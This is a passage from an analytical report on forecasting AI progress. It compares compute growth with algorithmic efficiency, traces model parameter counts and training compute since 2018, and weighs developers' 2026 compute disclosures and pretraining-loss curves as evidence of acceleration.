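The usual forecast multiplies compute growth by efficiency growth as if each could continue without the other. Whitfill and colleagues instead assume that researchers need experiments to find better methods. In their model, with A as accumulated efficiency gains and E as the compute used for experiments,

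**rate of change of A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ**

The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments speed up progress, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If compute E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of efficiency A eventually becomes λ/β times that of E. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore eventually halves the growth rate of efficiency.

These rates are on a logarithmic scale, so if compute growth slows from 4-fold to 2-fold a year, efficiency growth slows from 3.5-fold to about 1.9-fold. Effective compute then grows 3.7-fold a year instead of 14-fold. A forecaster who slowed compute growth but kept the 3.5-fold efficiency trend would project 343-fold growth in effective compute over three years, compared with 52-fold under this model.

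Whitfill and colleagues found that, if spending follows OpenAI's projection, AI agents able to complete one-month tasks 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the simple trend implies.

This result depends on compute being the main constraint on research. If researchers' time is also a constraint, AI systems that do research could keep efficiency improving even when compute growth slows. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. Halving research compute while keeping labour constant would slow progress by about 27%. Efficiency would still depend on compute, but less strongly than under Whitfill and colleagues' main assumption.

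Josephson writes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and test. Sparse models fit this pattern, since their advantage is smaller in experiments that use little compute.

A method that removes an obstacle to larger training runs may therefore let compute keep growing, and the larger runs can reveal or increase efficiency gains. A forecast that extrapolates past trends in both compute and efficiency already includes these effects. A forecast in which compute growth slows should keep the old efficiency trend only if there is reason to think it will continue.

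### Gains that run out

Most of the gains in this report have a limit. Utilization cannot exceed 100%, so a run at 40% can become at most 2.5 times as fast on the same chips. Switching from AdamW to Muon can halve training compute, but a developer can get that reduction only once.

Sparse designs have more room for further gains, but their returns also diminish. Under Tian and colleagues' formula, the gain of A.X K2's design at 10^22 FLOP can't exceed about 14, no matter how many experts are added.

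A forecaster should enter a gain that has a maximum as a single step. If a laboratory gained a factor of 7 from sparse layers in two years, continuing at that rate would give a factor of 49 after four years and more than 16,000 after ten. Both exceed a maximum of 14.

The trend can continue even though each method's gains run out, because researchers find new methods, but it is less certain to continue smoothly. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the change from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 72% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. If progress depends this much on a few large changes, a steady annual rate may describe the past well and still fail to predict a long gap before the next one.

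### Common errors

The table shows how far some common mistakes can move an estimate:

| Error | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Treating a larger parameter count as more compute | A GPU can hold a model ten times as large, so the forecaster multiplies effective compute by 10 | 10 times too high |
| Using total instead of active parameters | DeepSeek-V3's training compute comes out at 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 3.3 × 10^24 | 18 times too high |
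| Counting memory and sparsity separately | Twice the memory makes room for a sparse model with a gain of 7, and the forecaster enters 14 | 2 times too high |
| Counting restored utilization as a new gain | Chips double and utilization returns to its old level, but the forecaster enters 3 | 1.5 times too high |
| Adding a gain that the trend includes | The forecaster multiplies a two-year trend of 9 by 7 | 7 times too high |
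| Multiplying overlapping gains | Separate tests suggest 21.7, while the combined gain is 7.9 | 2.7 times too high |

Errors of this kind multiply when they occur together. Suppose a forecaster calculates DeepSeek-V3's training compute from its total parameters, then multiplies by an assumed efficiency gain of 7 for its sparse layers. The result is 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP of dense-equivalent compute. With active parameters and the same gain, it is 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If effective compute grows 12.3-fold a year, using total parameters puts the model about 14 months ahead of its real position.

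## Checking the method against the record since 2019

If this method is sound, engineering that fits a larger model onto the same GPUs should sometimes lead to larger models but seldom change how much compute developers use for training. Records of model sizes, training compute and pretraining loss allow a partial check, though it is harder for recent years because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the sizes of their main models.

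### Model sizes from 2018 to 2022

In 2021, a group of researchers published the parameter counts of 139 machine learning systems built since 1952. One reader asked for a version of their graph without mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, whose high total parameter counts can make the trend look steeper.

*Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) analysed a larger version of the dataset, with 238 systems. Model size grew by about 26% a year up to 2018, then almost eightfold a year from mid-2018 to 2022, doubling every four months. The trend line for those later years explains only 31% of the variation, and Villalobos and colleagues thought two separate groups might describe the data better. Models with fewer than 20 billion parameters grew about threefold a year, while the 27 with more than 70 billion showed no trend.

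Among the large language models, size seemed to fall over time because two early MoE models, Google's GShard and Switch Transformer, were larger than the dense models that followed. Without those two, the trend was flat. The largest dense language models did not grow measurably as a group in the two years after GPT-3, though the sample is small, with only 12 language models above 70 billion parameters.

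The faster growth began more than a year before the ZeRO paper, so ZeRO and offloading cannot have started it. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that researchers had turned to language, where models have many parameters relative to their training compute. Game-playing systems have very few. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, had fewer parameters than AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, yet its training took almost 100,000 times as much compute, counting the games it played against itself. When the largest experiments moved from games to language, model size could jump without a matching jump in compute. An earlier analysis found that compute growth sped up around 2015, three years before the change in size.

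### The gap between 20 and 70 billion parameters

Few models released between 2020 and 2022 had between 20 and 70 billion parameters. To test whether this was chance, Villalobos and colleagues fitted a steady exponential trend with random scatter and simulated the dataset 10,000 times. They put the probability of a gap this wide at about 1 in 100,000. For language models alone, the probability was 2%, which is much weaker evidence against chance. Nearly all the relevant models on either side of the gap were language models.

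One of their explanations for the gap is limited memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, a server with eight 40 GB GPUs can hold a model of 20 billion parameters. To train a larger one, a developer had to offload, which they understood to slow training a lot, or spread the model over several servers, which meant rewriting the training software. The rewrite takes about as much work for a model of 30 billion parameters as for one of 100 billion, so a developer who had done it had little reason to stop at 30 billion.

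The threshold certainly existed, but Villalobos and colleagues doubted that it explained the gap. None of the practitioners they wrote to named it as a major factor in choosing a model's size. EleutherAI, a research collective, did cite memory as a reason for stopping at 20 billion parameters, but it meant the memory needed to run the finished model, which would fit on one GPU at that size but not at 40 billion. Villalobos and colleagues also rejected the idea that only rich companies could cross the gap, since those companies had trained many of the models below it.

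An explanation that fitted the evidence somewhat better was that GPT-3 was ten times larger than any earlier language model, so developers who wanted to beat it built models at least as large, while others kept theirs small. Consistent with this, most of the models above the gap had set records for generating English or Chinese text. But the word-embedding model Word2vec had also been ten times larger than its predecessors, and no gap followed it.

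Later models filled the gap, including Mixtral 8x7B with 47 billion parameters and Qwen2.5-32B. This is consistent with either explanation, because GPUs gained memory and the software for splitting models improved, while Chinchilla showed that a 70-billion-parameter model could beat one four times its size. The gap is the most visible effect that memory limits may have had on model sizes, but its cause remains uncertain.

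### The forecast of 100 trillion parameters

Around 2021, some people expected models with 100 trillion parameters by 2023. This followed from the size trend, since growth of 0.9 orders of magnitude a year from GPT-3 in May 2020 reaches 100 trillion in mid-2023.

The trend was already failing at the time of the forecast. It implied a model of 3.3 trillion parameters by October 2021, when Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion. Some readers at the time replied that GPT-3 had been far above the earlier trend, so slower growth afterwards meant little. Others pointed to models with a trillion parameters or more, but some of these were tests that ran for only a few steps.

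A compute-based forecast would have given much later dates for a dense model. The table starts from GPT-3's 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP and assumes that training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models.

| Model with 100 trillion total parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Date on the compute trend |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, 300 billion tokens as for GPT-3 | 1.8 × 10^26 | late 2024 |
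| Dense, 20 tokens per parameter | 1.2 × 10^30 | early 2031 |
| Sparse, 33 total parameters per active one, 20 tokens per active parameter | 1.1 × 10^27 | early 2026 |

The first row assumes far too little text to train a good model, and it still misses 2023. A forecaster in 2021 would not have known the 20-to-1 ratio but could have rejected the forecast without it.

The last row fits the method less well. By this calculation, a developer with enough hardware could now train a sparse model of 100 trillion parameters, but no one has announced one. Developers have reasons to stay well below the compute limit, such as the cost of keeping all the experts in memory to serve users.

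Villalobos and colleagues predicted that dense models with more than 10 trillion parameters would probably need memory outside the GPUs, larger supercomputers or links between several supercomputers. Newer GPUs have weakened the memory part of that argument, since 2,000 H100s could hold a 10-trillion-parameter model at 16 bytes per parameter. But training it on 20 tokens per parameter would take those GPUs about 475 years at 40% utilization.

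### Smaller models, then larger sparse ones

After 2023, the leading models seem to have shrunk. In a 2024 analysis covered in The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. Unconfirmed reports had put the original GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion. Epoch AI based its estimates on the models' generation speed and price. GPT-4o generated 100 to 150 tokens per second at $10 per million tokens, much faster and cheaper than GPT-4.

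Such estimates deserve less trust than published sizes, so the table keeps them apart:

| Model | Year | Parameters | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion, all active | Published |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 2021 | 530 billion, all active | Published |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 2024 | 405 billion, all active | Published |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion, 104 billion active | Published |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 1.8 trillion | Unconfirmed reports |
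| GPT-4o | 2024 | about 200 billion | Estimate from speed and price |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | about 400 billion | Estimate from speed and price |

Epoch AI gave several reasons for the decline. Demand for AI services was higher than expected, which made cheap models valuable. Developers had learned to train smaller models on more text and to use distillation. Letting a model compute for longer on each question also reduced the need for large models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared the race for parameters to the earlier race for processor clock speeds, which stalled.

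Parameter counts have since started growing again through the use of MoE layers. The largest model in the published part of the table has five times as many parameters as Megatron-Turing NLG, but for each token it uses only a fifth as many as that model did, and fewer than GPT-3 did. If the table counted only the parameters used for each token, the leading published models would get smaller between 2021 and 2026.

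Developers reportedly plan models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, at most a tenth of the size some people had expected by 2023. Epoch AI forecast in 2024 that sizes would grow less than tenfold in three years, and that models of 1 to 10 trillion parameters might be better and cheaper than models of 100 trillion. Two years later, Kimi K3 is about 1.6 times the reported size of GPT-4, so the forecast has held up for models of known size.

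### Training compute over the same years

Training compute did not follow these swings in size. Llama 3.1-405B used about 120 times as much compute as GPT-3 but had only 2.3 times as many parameters. Compute therefore grew about 3.2-fold a year over four years, while other leading models were getting smaller by Epoch AI's estimates.

Epoch AI's latest growth rates, from autumn 2026, describe chips and company budgets rather than single training runs. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Anthropic's spending on compute, which was $433 million in 2023, is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. Only part of this money goes into training runs, so the largest run can grow more slowly than a company's compute budget.

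Neither ZeRO nor offloading produced a visible break in the compute series. The known changes in growth rate came around 2015 for compute and in 2018 for model size, both before ZeRO. The one sudden jump afterwards was GPT-3, and OpenAI split that model's matrices and layers among its GPUs. MoE layers clearly raised total parameter counts, first with GShard and Switch Transformer and again since 2025, but had no clear effect on training compute.

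Memory engineering may have affected compute growth even though the trend stayed smooth. If no one had found a way to divide models, growth might have slowed in 2020. The record is consistent with these methods having removed an obstacle, but it does not support the view that they sped up compute growth beyond the earlier trend.

### What Anthropic disclosed about its compute

Anthropic disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of its Claude models of that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which gave outsiders a rare chance to check their compute estimates. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers the statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. Some of the models below that level advanced the frontier, and some used far less compute. McCandlish added that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude and that he believes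 Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. According to backslashN, the figures include reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports Jared Kaplan's explanation from the same day. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said algorithmic progress has been so rapid in recent years that it has dominated the growth in capabilities. He thinks a developer might even stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in one run. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

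"Most" allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP without contradicting the statement. If the largest runs of mid-2026 used 10^26 FLOP, compute has grown about 2.6-fold a year since GPT-3, but if they used 10^27, it has grown about 3.8-fold a year.

Outsiders have three main ways to estimate a developer's compute, and the disclosure exposes a weakness in each.

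*my picture of the present in ai* gives an estimate of about 10^27 FLOP each for Mythos and Spud, OpenAI's model of early 2026. The estimate assumes a site drawing 300 megawatts, or about 200,000 H100s, running for three months at 40% utilization with 8-bit numbers, which comes to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Halving all four of the number of chips, the time, the utilization and the speed of the number format would cut the result by a factor of 16, to 8 × 10^25. Each of these changes is plausible, and public data on data centres provide little information about how much of a site one run occupied.

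Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times larger. But prices also depend on profit margins and server utilization. To reconcile Anthropic's disclosure with its prices, Nesov lowered his assumed utilization from 60–70% to about 40%.

**Capability.** Someone who assumes that a stronger model must have used more compute will overestimate the compute of an efficient developer, sometimes by a large factor. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the small AI company Magic matched the base model of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with about one-fiftieth of the FLOP, roughly half of what GPT-3 took.

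For a given measured capability, overestimating compute means underestimating efficiency. If effective compute has grown 12.3-fold a year, 3.8-fold growth in training compute implies 3.2-fold growth in efficiency, while 2.6-fold growth in compute implies 4.7-fold growth in efficiency. The two forecasts agree until growth in either compute or efficiency slows. If compute stopped growing and efficiency kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would grow 3.2-fold a year under the first forecast and 4.7-fold under the second.

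The same errors carry over into published efficiency estimates. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) combined capability scores with Epoch AI's compute estimates and found that the compute needed to match earlier models fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. If those compute estimates were right in 2023 but four times too high in 2025, the true annual factor would be twice as large.

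### The drop in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Loss measures pretraining more directly than size or compute does. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's losses on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wanted developers to use the measure in shared safety standards. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, and an unreleased model from November 2026 reached 0.732.

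Cotra and Denain, of the AI evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The plausible range for the acceleration is roughly 4 to 10 times, according to 机器之心.

The factor of seven depends heavily on a very slow period before the break. thezvi (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by an average of 0.057 a year, and the recent rate is 2.7 times that.

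Anthropic's losses show a smaller change. They fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or 0.020 a year. They then fell at almost the same rate to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the best released model in November. Only the unreleased models suggest an acceleration. The best of these reached 0.225 in November, which means losses fell about twice as fast after April as before. The two companies measured loss on different text, so their values are not comparable, but the shapes of the curves suggest that much of OpenAI's acceleration was specific to OpenAI.

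Loss also misses large gains that come after pretraining. The table sets OpenAI's losses beside AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores on many benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

Reinforcement learning raised the score by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 while loss hardly moved. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a much lower score. In 2026, by contrast, loss fell much faster, but Epoch AI's index did not speed up to match. METR researchers have since hypothesized that this happened because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs, as reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

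### Why loss might have fallen faster

Part of the break could come from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility, according to thezvi, who doubts it but notes that OpenAI called the test set small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the newer models would look worse than they were. That might hide progress in the slow period and exaggerate the contrast with 2026, but a change made in 2024 could not by itself cause a steep fall two years later.

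gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that delayed research and resumed scaling arrived together. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished Spud, which its president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud's date matches the break in METR's graph. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would also leave time for another large run, since outsiders usually put those at three to four months. gw does not claim that this is certainly right, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

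This account fits the evidence well, explaining why OpenAI's loss was flat for so long and why Anthropic's curve bends less. But it relies on public remarks and on what industry observers believe about OpenAI's failed runs, and OpenAI has not published the compute of the models involved.

Another possible explanation is that AI systems now speed up AI research. METR had unusual access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR believes AI probably drove much of the gain in benchmark scores, though METR had no decisive evidence.

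The forum user nostalgebraist suggests a simpler explanation for the same scores in a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. Anthropic may have reached large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. A later start could explain the benchmark scores, but not a faster fall in pretraining loss, which reinforcement learning does not affect.

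Sparse models and memory could have contributed too. Some outside analysts argue that models with several trillion total parameters became practical to serve only in late 2025, when Google and Anthropic had enough servers with large pools of fast memory, and that OpenAI had to wait until 2026 for similar machines. If so, adding experts would have lowered the loss with little extra training compute. The timing fits, and *my picture of the present in ai* also identifies total parameter count as what set Mythos and Spud apart. But no one outside the companies knows how many parameters these models have.

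Outsiders therefore cannot tell from public data how much of the recent progress came from sparsity or memory engineering. They would need each model's total and active parameters, training tokens and compute, along with the loss of a dense model trained by the same recipe. OpenAI and Anthropic have published none of these figures for the models in their loss series, apart from Anthropic's upper bound on the compute of most of its 2026 models.

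The forecast depends heavily on which explanation is right. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.732 in November 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the recent rate, about seven months at the four-year average, and almost a year and a half at the rate before 2026. The slower rates are more likely if the recent speedup came from a one-time release of delayed research, while AI-driven research could sustain the fastest rate.

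### How the five questions perform

The five questions for placing an advance in a forecast do best on the early episodes, for which developers published sizes and token counts:

| Episode | What the questions imply | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| ZeRO-Infinity fits 32 trillion parameters on 512 GPUs (2021) | Compute was the limit, so leave the forecast alone | No developer announced a trained dense model of anything like that size |
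| Developers divide models among GPUs (2019–2021) | A removed obstacle, so keep extrapolating compute | Compute kept growing with no visible break |
| Leading models shrink (2024) | Parameter count is not a factor, so do not lower the forecast | Capability scores rose faster |
| Sparse models pass a trillion parameters (2025–2026) | Count active parameters, and add only savings beyond the trend | Compute estimates for models of known size are sound, but the total efficiency gain is unknown |
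| OpenAI's loss falls faster (2026) | Measure the gain of the whole recipe and compare it with the trend | Outsiders cannot make the measurement |

The 2024 episode is the clearest success. Anyone who measured progress by parameter count would have seen a decline, but Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its capability index to April of that year, roughly when reasoning models began to appear.

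These results somewhat overstate how well the method would have worked in 2021, because forecasters then had only the 2020 scaling law for judging whether memory was limiting training. They would have reached the same answer for a model with 100 trillion parameters, but the answer for one with a few hundred billion would have been much less clear.

The hardest question about recent progress is whether the efficiency trend already includes a given gain. Magic's result is one of the few public comparisons of whole training recipes. It came about five months after DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and its 50-fold saving is far above the 1.6-fold to 2.6-fold gain expected in that time from a trend of 3-fold to 10-fold a year. But DeepSeek's recipe may have been well behind the best private ones, in which case much of the gain was catching up. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the saving came from sparse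 layers and how much from Magic's other improvements.

Developers could settle the question with measurements they probably already make. Davidson has asked AI companies to publish data on their algorithmic progress, including how it depends on scale. The useful test for sparse layers would be to train models using the current recipe, with and without those layers, at several compute budgets, then do the same with the recipe from a year earlier.
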